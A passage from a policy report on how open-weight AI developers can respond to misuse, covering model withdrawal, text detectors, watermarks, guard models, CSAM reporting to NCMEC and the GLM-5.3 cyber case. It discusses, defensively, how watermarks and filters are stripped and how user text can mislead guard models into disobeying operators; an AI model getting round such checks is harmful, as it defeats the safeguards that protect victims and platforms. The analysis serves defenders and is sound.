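As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that newcomers who would go to the official page account for 30% of future misuse, and people with saved copies or derivatives account for the rest. Deleting the page blocks all of the newcomers at first, but 80% of them find a substitute, so the withdrawal averts 0.30 × 1 × 0.20, or 6%, of the harm. If hubs also removed mirrors and harmful derivatives, and only half of the newcomers found a substitute, it would avert 15%. The example shows why the developer's own deletion is a small part of what withdrawal could achieve.

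Thiel had asked for this wider effort from the start. He told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions without safeguards that people often used for abuse. Thorn also wants platforms to remove models that can produce CSAM until someone has made them safer. It acknowledges that platforms often do not know which models can produce it, and that platforms whose business is providing models have a financial reason to keep them.

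### Research and publicity

Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes research on it harder to reproduce. Researchers need the same weights to repeat an experiment, because a newer model may give a different result. LAION similarly argues that open training data lets others reproduce studies and find faults. Thiel's investigation depended on LAION-5B being public.

LAION requires researchers to give their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download its re-released, cleaned list. A developer could likewise remove a model from public download but keep an archived copy for researchers, and publish its hash so that they can check whether a mirror is identical. Some copies would probably leak, but that adds little risk when the same files are already circulating.

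Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a harder case than most because image generators can memorise individual training pictures. Thorn notes that lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a model that has memorised a picture contains a copy of it. If it does, even a restricted archive of a model trained on CSAM could be legally and morally unacceptable. The case for an archive is stronger for a model whose only problem is a dangerous capability.

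The other common objection is that withdrawing a model publicizes it. This may have happened with WizardLM-2, whose removal made the news, though nobody knows how many people downloaded it for that reason. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already famous, and offenders had been using it for more than a year, so they could not have learned much from news of its removal. Publicity is riskier for an obscure derivative, because a public notice could lead misusers to a file they had never heard of. In that case, the developer can ask the hub to remove it privately and notify known lawful users directly.

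## Releasing detectors and guard models: from GPT-2 to gpt-oss-safeguard

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept working after Runway deleted the model's page. A developer that can't disable existing copies of its model can still publish tools that help others deal with misuse. Platforms, journalists and police can use a detector to judge whether circulating content came from AI, whoever made it. A guard model, which screens another model's inputs and outputs, protects only the services that choose to run it.

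A detector mainly helps where the harm depends on people mistaking AI content for something else, as with a cloned voice asking for money. It is less useful against malware, which does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it. Platforms can block copies of a reported file by matching its fingerprint, so they need a detector only for new content.

### OpenAI's text detectors

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. Before releasing the largest, it published a basic detector and a collection of the models' outputs. For each version, the collection included 250,000 texts from unrestricted random sampling and 250,000 from sampling limited to the model's 40 most likely choices at each step. OpenAI also supplied 250,000 web documents for comparison.

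OpenAI released a stronger detector with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. Its researchers had further trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish GPT-2's output from web documents. The detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. The announcement did not include a false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. OpenAI thought 95% was too low to rely on the detector alone, and wanted people to combine it with human judgement and metadata. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, so the detector was a precaution.

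OpenAI also measured the 95% figure under fairly favourable conditions, testing the detector on text from the same model it was trained to detect. Accuracy depended heavily on the sampling methods used in training and testing, and text from larger models was harder to detect. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Detectors had low accuracy on the resulting propaganda, although the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. Developers responding to misuse often face this harder case, because the content may come from a modified version of their model.

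In January 2023, OpenAI released a more general detector for text from many developers' models. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained it on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI took it offline on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

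The 2023 detector had to cover many models, and OpenAI had set it to flag a text only when it was very confident, so the drop from 95% to 26% does not show that detection got worse. But the detector's weaknesses matter for serious misuse. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and many scam messages are shorter than that. It was also unreliable on code and much worse in languages other than English.

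The detector was sometimes extremely confident and wrong on texts unlike those in its training data. OpenAI describes this as a known fault of neural network classifiers, so it should also affect detectors of generated images and cloned voices, though the results for text don't measure how much. A platform choosing such a detector should ask how it performs on output from models and derivatives that its makers left out of the training data.

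### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a platform are machine-written. A detector with the 95% detection rate from 2019 and an assumed false-positive rate of 5% would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so only about 16% of its 590 flags would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of posts that are machine-made, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

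share of flags that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 posts under different assumptions. Its second row uses the error rates that OpenAI published in 2023.

| Machine-made posts | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% | 26 | 891 | 3% |
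| 100 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

Catching every machine-made post would barely improve the first result, because human posts are far more common and produce nearly all the errors. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.5% would make about two in three flags correct. The same detector's flags would also be far more reliable if half of the posts were machine-made, which might be true of accounts a platform already suspects of fraud.

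A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still reasonably be used to save reviewers work. In the first example, a reviewer who reads only the flagged posts has 590 to check instead of 10,000, and can still find 95 of the 100 machine-written ones. But automatically deleting all 590 would also remove 495 posts written by people.

Investigators can also look at an account's posts together. At the same assumed rates, an account with 20 posts written by a person would get one flag on average, while an account with 20 posts of GPT-2 text would get 19. This may be why the Middlebury researchers still saw some value in inaccurate detectors. The comparison is less reliable if errors cluster, because a detector may flag nearly everything by a person whose style resembles a model's.

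### What the developer can add

Once weights are public, anyone can generate samples to train a detector. OpenAI gave detection as a reason for releasing the largest GPT-2. The developer's main advantage is therefore early access. Before release, it can generate samples or let outside researchers use the model privately, so that a detector is ready when the weights become public.

The developer also knows what outsiders have to guess, such as what data the model was trained on and which settings most users will keep. The human-written documents that OpenAI compared with GPT-2's output came from the same collection as the model's training data. They were probably a harder test than unrelated human writing, because GPT-2 had learned to imitate documents like them.

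Much of this advantage is gone by the time someone discovers misuse. Detector makers then mostly need samples from the derivative that misusers have, and only the police, a platform or a hub may have a copy. If the derivative is public, the developer can download it and generate samples itself. The developer generally cannot lawfully generate CSAM, however, so it would have to offer its technical knowledge to an organisation that is legally allowed to handle such material.

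Developers also have to decide who gets the detector. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that publishing its detector would help some people evade it, but released it to support research. People can also edit AI text to get past a detector, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long term. A developer could give a detector only to platforms and police, which would make it harder for misusers to test their content against it. But outsiders could not measure its errors, and someone it wrongly flagged would have trouble challenging the result. Private sharing makes most sense when a few trained investigators will use the detector and check its results.

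### Watermarks in open models

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output, such as slight changes to an image's pixels, that the corresponding software can detect. A well-designed watermark should produce few false positives, because human work is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance.

The operator of a closed model can watermark everything it sends to customers. With an open-weight model, the program that adds the watermark runs on the user's computer, and the user can leave it out. A developer can instead train the model to produce the watermark, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by further training or by editing the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a technical update to the *International AI Safety Report*, add that people can remove or forge watermarks with relatively simple processing. A missing watermark therefore does not show that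 a person made the content, and a forged one could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

Watermarks are also a poor response to misuse that has already happened, because a developer can only add one to the next version, and misusers have a reason to keep using the old version.

Developers can also watermark the weights, so that someone who obtains a copy of the model can identify it. Related methods infer which base model a derivative came from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because people can defeat them with some effort but they may still be useful. The Institute, a government research body, expects the main obstacle to be getting hubs to adopt them. A hub that adopted them could trace some derivatives whose uploaders had left out the original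 model's name and licence. Xu and colleagues found many such omissions. Police could use the same methods on a model from a suspect's computer, but not on a picture alone, because the methods require the model itself.

Watermarks in content still help researchers study how AI material spreads, according to the Institute. Many ordinary users have no reason to remove them. But counts based on watermarks will miss some of the most harmful material, because people who expect the police to look for them have a reason to remove the watermarks.

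### How a guard model works

OpenAI released two guard models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both are fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models and have the same Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the models apply a service's own rules.

Suppose a company that hosts open-weight models learns that customers are using them to write messages impersonating banks. It first writes a policy that defines the forbidden content and any exceptions, such as examples for training bank staff to recognise fraud. It then gives the guard model this policy and the content to judge, which can be a customer's request, the model's answer or a whole conversation. The guard model reasons through the policy in writing and produces a verdict. The company then decides how to respond, such as by blocking the answer, asking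 an employee to review it or taking no action.

Some guards return a score instead of a verdict, so the service has to choose a threshold above which it will act. In Meta's example for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a harmless prompt scores 0.001 and an attempt to override a model's instructions scores 1.000, but real prompts can fall anywhere in between. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A service using gpt-oss-safeguard can make a similar adjustment by writing a stricter or looser policy. OpenAI often launches its own models with strict policies, then revises them as it learns more about the risks.

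This flexibility is useful when a developer has just discovered misuse. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, not from the written rules, so changing the rules means retraining it. A service that runs gpt-oss-safeguard can change the policy text the same day. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms and for services that have too few examples to train a good classifier. The developer of a misused model could write a policy for the misuse and send it to every host that serves the model. It would have to leave out dangerous technical details, because many companies would see the policy.

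Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* is a more standardised guard model, trained on 14 categories of hazard, including child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. Llama Guard 4 labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and lists any hazard categories it falls into. It has 12 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor. It accepts images as well as text, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text.

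### How much guard models catch

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often each guard model classified a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the original gpt-oss models, so the extra training helped. A much larger OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2%.

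These scores understate how accurate the models are on a single policy, because one mistake on any policy made the whole answer count as wrong. If a guard model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI did not say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

OpenAI also tested the guards on two public collections of texts and reported F1 scores. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right, and is high only when both are. Both guards scored 82.9% on a moderation set that OpenAI had published in 2022. On ToxicChat, a set of requests that users had sent to an open-source chatbot, they scored between 79% and 80%, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0%. Neither test is strong evidence of how well the guards would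 recognise a serious attempt to make a weapon. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these guards, and may be preferable for complex risks.

A developer that only publishes weights has no usage records to collect so many examples from. Companies that also run closed services, such as OpenAI, could help a great deal by sharing suitable examples or classifiers trained on them.

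The published results for Llama Guard 4 are easier to relate to everyday use. NVIDIA reproduces scores from Meta's own tests on model responses. On English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, both slightly better than the previous version. It caught between 41% and 61% of unsafe responses in the other three tests, which covered multilingual text, prompts with one image, and prompts with several images.

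The base-rate problem also applies to guards. If 100 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, a guard with the English error rates would correctly flag 69 of them and wrongly flag 1,089 safe responses, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. The English F1 score of 61% implies that about 55% of flags were right in Meta's test, where unsafe responses must have been much more common. A service that blocked every flagged response would annoy many lawful customers. Some would be security researchers, whose work can resemble an attack, as Hugging Face found when closed models' safeguards obstructed its investigation in July 2026.

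OpenAI reduces the problem in its own services by checking in two stages. In areas such as biology, small, fast classifiers first select anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews the selection. This also limits the computing power needed, but in some recent launches safety reasoning still took as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. A host that competes on price may not want to pay for that much.

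Guards can also be vulnerable because the text they read may include a misuser's instructions meant to mislead them. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its guard models disobey the operator's instructions. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI tested the guards as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results may differ when they classify content. The results still give a host reason to test a guard against hostile input before depending on it.

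### Who runs a guard, and who leaves it out

A company that serves models to the public has good reasons to run a guard, including protecting its reputation and limiting its legal risk. The messaging company Discord, for example, helped test gpt-oss-safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute thinks such add-on safeguards can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give other companies something to build into their products. Casper and colleagues also think releasing filters with open weights is very valuable, even though users can trivially disable them.

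One advantage of releasing a guard over withdrawing a model is that a host can use the same guard for all the models it offers. Someone who switches from Llama to Qwen on that host will face the same check, so switching models is less likely to help them. They can still move to a host without a guard or run a model themselves.

However accurate a guard is, it can only block misuse on services that use it. Llama Guard 4's 69% stop rate for unsafe English responses applies only to those services. If they accounted for a fifth of a model's misuse, the guard would block at most about 14% of the total, and less if blocked users found another route. A criminal service that sells harmful output has no reason to install a guard. Some checks, such as the software a DNA supplier uses to screen orders, don't need the misuser's cooperation.

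Developers can leave the choice of whether to use a guard model to the user, as Meta did with its recent open-weight model Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as designed to run locally and dates its release to 10 August. In the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails and says that it tested the model in systems with filters on prompts and responses. But the files it lists for release do not include a guard model. A company could add Llama Guard 4, which would also check the images that Muse Glimmer accepts, but someone using the model on a home computer to prepare a crime can run it without a guard.

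## Reporting to police and child-safety hotlines: the Anderegg prosecution

American prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Holmen, Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of young children. He ran the model on his own laptop, where no host's guard model could screen what he did, according to their account. Police found him because he sent some of the images to a boy on Instagram, and Instagram reported it. Prosecutors do not mention the model's developer in their account of how he was caught.

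Reporting a misuser to the police has a large advantage over ending a licence or withdrawing a model, which leaves the misuser free to download another model. A misuser who goes to prison has almost no way to do that, but misusers are hard to find.

### From an Instagram message to a search warrant

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024) gives the prosecutors' account. In October 2023, an Instagram user explained to a 15-year-old how he made images with Stable Diffusion, then sent the teenager several sexual images of young boys. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported this to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC receives reports of suspected child exploitation from American companies and makes them available to the police. Wisconsin police received two reports about the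 Instagram account in November.

The police still had to work out who was using the account. They obtained a warrant for its contents and used information from Instagram to trace it to an internet connection in Anderegg's name. In February 2024 they searched his home and took his laptop, two phones and other devices.

They found Stable Diffusion on the laptop, along with a graphical interface for it and add-ons that other users had made to improve its depiction of genitals. They also found more than 13,000 AI-generated images. Hundreds, and possibly thousands, showed nude or partly clothed young children in a sexual way. Prosecutors attributed the model to Stability AI but gave no version, so it is unclear whether it was the one that Runway later withdrew.

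The investigation also led to a separate state charge that Anderegg had sexually assaulted a child under 13. If that allegation is true, a report about generated images exposed the abuse of a real child. No change to the model could have done that, though one case can't show how often such reports do.

The prosecutors also wrote that they caught Anderegg "only" because Instagram detected what he sent on a single day. He had discussed sharing images on the messaging service Telegram. If Instagram had used end-to-end encryption by default, so that even Meta couldn't read the messages, the company would probably have had nothing to report unless the boy had complained. Police had already searched Anderegg's home in 2020, after someone there tried to download known abuse images, but nobody brought charges. The prosecutors were arguing that he was too dangerous to release, so they had a reason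 to stress how easily he could avoid detection.

### Private possession and the First Amendment

In May 2024, a federal indictment charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a minor. The government accepts that the images do not show any real child, according to the Seventh Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors therefore used an obscenity law that applies even if the child in the image does not exist.

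Anderegg argued that he had a right to possess and produce obscene material in his own home, The Independent reported. In 2025, Judge James Peterson agreed that he had a right to possess it there and dismissed the possession charge, but left the other three charges in place. The government appealed, but on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal.

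The judges had to reconcile their ruling with three Supreme Court decisions, which they set out in the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state cannot punish someone for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish home possession of sexual images of real children, because those images record abuse and the demand for them encourages more. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban that covered computer-generated images even when they involved no real child and were not obscene. Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene, showed no real child, and were in his home.

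The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that viewing them could make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would help shrink the market for real abuse images. It also said that generated images had become so realistic that prosecutors would struggle to prove which ones showed real children. The Seventh Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002.

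The argument about realism has become much stronger since 2002, when Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government might be justified in restricting some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prosecute the unlawful ones. Two of the three appeals judges wrote a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for further guidance and noting that some experts think technology may have reached that point. But an appeals court cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and the judges said they had "some misgivings" about the result.

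The ruling is narrow. It does not protect making or sharing such images, and the Supreme Court has treated altered pictures of real children differently from wholly generated ones. But a report that a man has generated images on his computer may no longer support a federal possession charge in those three states. This makes it more important to report whether he sent them to someone or whether they show a recognisable child, since either detail gives prosecutors a much stronger basis for charges.

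### Who has to report

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires certain companies to tell NCMEC when they become aware of suspected CSAM on their services. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children for sexual acts. It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report, as NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* explains. The law does not require companies to search for offences.

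The duty applies only to a "provider", which Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258E (Definitions)* defines as an electronic communication service provider or a remote computing service. The first category covers services that let people send messages, such as Instagram. The second covers services that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system, according to the definition published by GovInfo, the US government's document service.

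A developer that runs its model for customers appears to be a provider, because it processes their requests on its own machines. A model hub that stores users' files for the public probably is too. A developer that only publishes weights on somebody else's hub does not appear to be one, because it does not carry messages, store the public's files or process anyone's requests. It would therefore have no duty under this law to report a harmful derivative it found, even one based on its own model.

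Many open-weight developers also run a hosted version of their models, which complicates their duty to report. NCMEC describes the duty as covering what companies find on their own platforms and servers. Meta, for example, has to report what it finds on Instagram. A company that hears about an offence on a stranger's laptop may have no duty to report it, even if it must report the same conduct by a customer.

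Developers the law doesn't cover can still report voluntarily. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, members of the public sent more than 170,000 reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, and 23% of them are based outside the United States and registered voluntarily. A Chinese or European developer could register too.

### What a developer knows that police can use

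An open-weight developer knows the most about people who use the hosted version of its model. It may have their account names, payment details, IP addresses, prompts and uploaded pictures, which is roughly what Instagram had on Anderegg. These records help police investigate offenders who use the hosted service, but more careful offenders can download the weights instead.

Public posts are the next best source. People discuss models on hubs, in chat groups and on the developer's own support forum, and some describe what they are making. A developer that sees such a post can report its URL, along with the username and time, and explain technical terms that police may not recognise. The developer should leave the investigation to the police and not accuse the user publicly, because an accusation could warn the suspect or harm an innocent person.

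If the developer finds a derivative made for producing CSAM, it can report the hub page, the uploader's name and the file's hash. It can also name the base model and explain what the file adds to it. The police can ask the hub who uploaded the file, and the hub can remove it and search for identical copies. Uploaders matter because one person's file can make abuse easier for many others, as the add-ons on Anderegg's laptop show. However, an add-on that produces realistic adult anatomy is not evidence that its maker intended anyone to use it on images of children.

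Developers may also find abuse images in their training data, as outside researchers did with LAION-5B. The useful facts to report are where the image came from and whether it is still online, because NCMEC can use a web address to contact the site hosting it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and sites took 2.6 days on average to take the images or videos down. Such a report may lead to the removal of an image that is still hurting a victim, but it doesn't identify anyone who has misused the model.

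### What the 2025 figures count

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023, when it received 4,700. It received 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The 2025 total included these categories:

| Subject of the reports | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' reports about training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
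| Other CSAM that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |

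The three categories about users making, possessing or altering abuse material with AI add up to about 182,000 reports, roughly an eighth of the total. Nearly three-quarters of the total came from Amazon's training data.

Those Amazon reports were at first widely mistaken for reports of AI-generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, had wondered what was happening at the company. The reports came from Amazon comparing its training data with hashes of known abuse images. All 380,000 concerned matches with images of real victims, and Amazon said that none concerned AI-generated material.

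Without Amazon's 1.1 million, the 2025 figure is about 400,000, still six times the 2024 total. Offences did not necessarily rise sixfold, because companies have also changed how much they look for and report. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material in AI training*. More abuse, more users and better detection may each explain part of that increase.

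The figures have a more serious gap for open-weight models. The published categories do not separate open from closed models, and most companies that can see how AI is used run the models on their own machines. Someone who generates thousands of images offline may never appear in the figures. Anderegg's messages led to two reports, while his laptop held 13,000 images.

### Why a bare tip achieves little

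NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the images and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it gives too little information, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so dividing either figure by that total may give a misleading percentage.

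Meta's report about Anderegg was useful because it concerned an identifiable account and specific images. Meta also noted that at least one image looked computer-generated, and in the message history the user explained how he had made the images. If Stability AI had instead told NCMEC that people were using Stable Diffusion to make CSAM, the report would have been true, but police could not have identified a suspect from it.

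Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) that Amazon's reports contained "very little to almost no information". Amazon replied in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC that its reports would lack detail when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. Amazon was still right to look for the images and keep them out of its models, but NCMEC could not ask a website to remove an image without knowing where it came from.

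Smaller AI companies have had similar trouble. NCMEC listed 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025 and gave no location for the offence in more than half of them. Four were AI businesses or divisions: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, X.AI and Invoke AI, which makes software for running image generators. Without a location, NCMEC can make a report available to federal police but can't send it to the right local force. It saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026, so companies could fix at least part of the problem.

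Poor reports also use up time. Companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025. In WPR's *People using AI to create child porn is a growing problem*, Wisconsin attorney general Josh Kaul described "enormous growth" in tips and expected AI to make enforcement harder by producing huge numbers of images quickly. Software can recognise copies of a known image by their hash, so a person may not have to examine every copy. But a newly generated image has no match, so someone may have to decide whether it shows a real child who needs help.

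Companies could make that decision easier by labelling AI images, but they rarely do. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had labelled just over 11,000, although NCMEC added an option for this to its form in October 2023. A detector from the model's developer could help, but if it labelled a photograph of real abuse as AI-generated, an investigator might give the child in it a lower priority. Some offenders may also edit real photographs to make them look AI-generated, as the two appeals judges noted.

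### Testing a model without committing the offence

If a developer hears that its model can produce CSAM and tries to reproduce the problem, as it normally would, a successful test may itself be a crime. The law used against Anderegg prohibits producing an obscene image of a minor even if the minor does not exist, so an employee who prompts a model to see whether it will make one is taking a legal risk. The Seventh Circuit's ruling does little to reduce this risk, because it concerned possession in a private home, not production in a company's office. The image might also resemble a real child, especially if the model has memorised training pictures.

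Developers can lawfully run some tests that help them judge whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images. They can check whether it produces explicit images of adults and, separately, whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. If it does both, they should assume that it may be able to combine them, as Thorn has warned. They can also search the training data for known abuse images by comparing hashes. Finally, they can send forbidden text prompts to a system with image generation switched off and see whether its filter blocks them. This last test is of little use for an open-weight image model, because a user can remove the filter.

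A model that passes these tests could still be unsafe. A model trained without explicit images may not produce them in the developer's tests, but may produce them after someone installs an add-on like those on Anderegg's laptop. Testing with such add-ons would be more realistic, but it would also bring the developer closer to making the illegal material.

In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised bodies, including AI developers and child-safety organisations, test models for this ability without breaking the law. Such tests would give developers direct evidence before release, when they can still change the model or keep the weights private. After release, a test could mainly help justify asking hubs to remove the model. Testers would also need strict rules on who sees the images and when to destroy them, since the tests would produce the material the law is meant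 to suppress.

### What companies promised in 2024

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, published child-safety principles called Safety by Design. The companies that signed included Stability AI, Meta and Mistral AI, which all publish open-weight models, as well as Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They promised to remove CSAM from training data and report it, to test models for child-safety risks before release, and to keep looking for misuse afterwards.

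In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon repeats its commitment to the principles and describes its financial support for NCMEC. Its scanning of training data is better evidence that it acted on the commitment, since NCMEC received the results. But the scanning also shows that a company can report an enormous number of images while giving investigators almost nothing to use, so the number of reports is a poor measure of whether it has kept its commitment. The share of reports that NCMEC could refer to police or use to get an image removed would be more informative.

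Even that measure would suit a hosted service better than published weights. The prosecutors in Anderegg's case cited the companies' pledge and pointed out that safer future versions would do little to stop a skilled offender from running an old one. For released models, a developer could publish how many harmful derivatives it had found and reported, how many of them were removed by model hubs, and how long each removal took.

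## Warning governments and defenders: GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

Police need a suspect, but people who break into computer networks often work from abroad under false names. Their possible victims are easier to identify, because anyone who runs vulnerable software is at risk. If a developer learns that its model can help with such attacks, it can warn the people who defend that software, which may prevent harm even if nobody finds an attacker.

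In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu AI, gave something close to a warning about its own model, GLM-5.3. It announced that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights.

### From announcement to open weights

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during this training. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the scores that Z.AI announced on 14 August. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Z.AI reported 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.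 GLM-5.3 did worse than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% compared with 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these results at the time.

Z.AI said it would use the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the framework with Z.AI, say vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before wider access. But My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available through Z.AI's coding products and online service from launch day, so the first stage may have been less exclusive than the framework suggests.

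eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, so it is not a disinterested observer.

Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its systems had found in 269 open-source projects. Experts had screened the findings and removed duplicates. Z.AI had made only 53 public and was keeping the rest under embargo while it notified the projects. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

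Z.AI released the weights after the period of testing with partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). By 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in the past month. The number of people using it could be much lower, since one company may download a model many times. Z.AI had acknowledged in its announcement that it would lose control over how people used or modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

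Neither the September model card nor the later framework mentions any further warning from Z.AI after the release. The card lists scores and software for running the model but gives defenders no advice. The framework says that if a developer finds an unacceptable risk after release, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". It mentions shared early-warning mechanisms but does not explain how to give a warning. Z.AI may have contacted governments or companies privately. The best-known public warnings came from an American government body and a competitor.

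### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledges its value to defenders.

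Anthropic's best-known result comes from ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had caused alarm in April, succeeded in 56 attempts (14%). Z.AI's score of 54.4% on the same benchmark is higher because it gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit.

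The two models were also close on a harder Anthropic benchmark, where GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did not succeed on any. Four successes are weak evidence on their own, but Z.AI's own ExploitBench results also put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%. A misuser who lost access to GLM-5.3 would therefore have had to use a noticeably weaker open model, at least in September.

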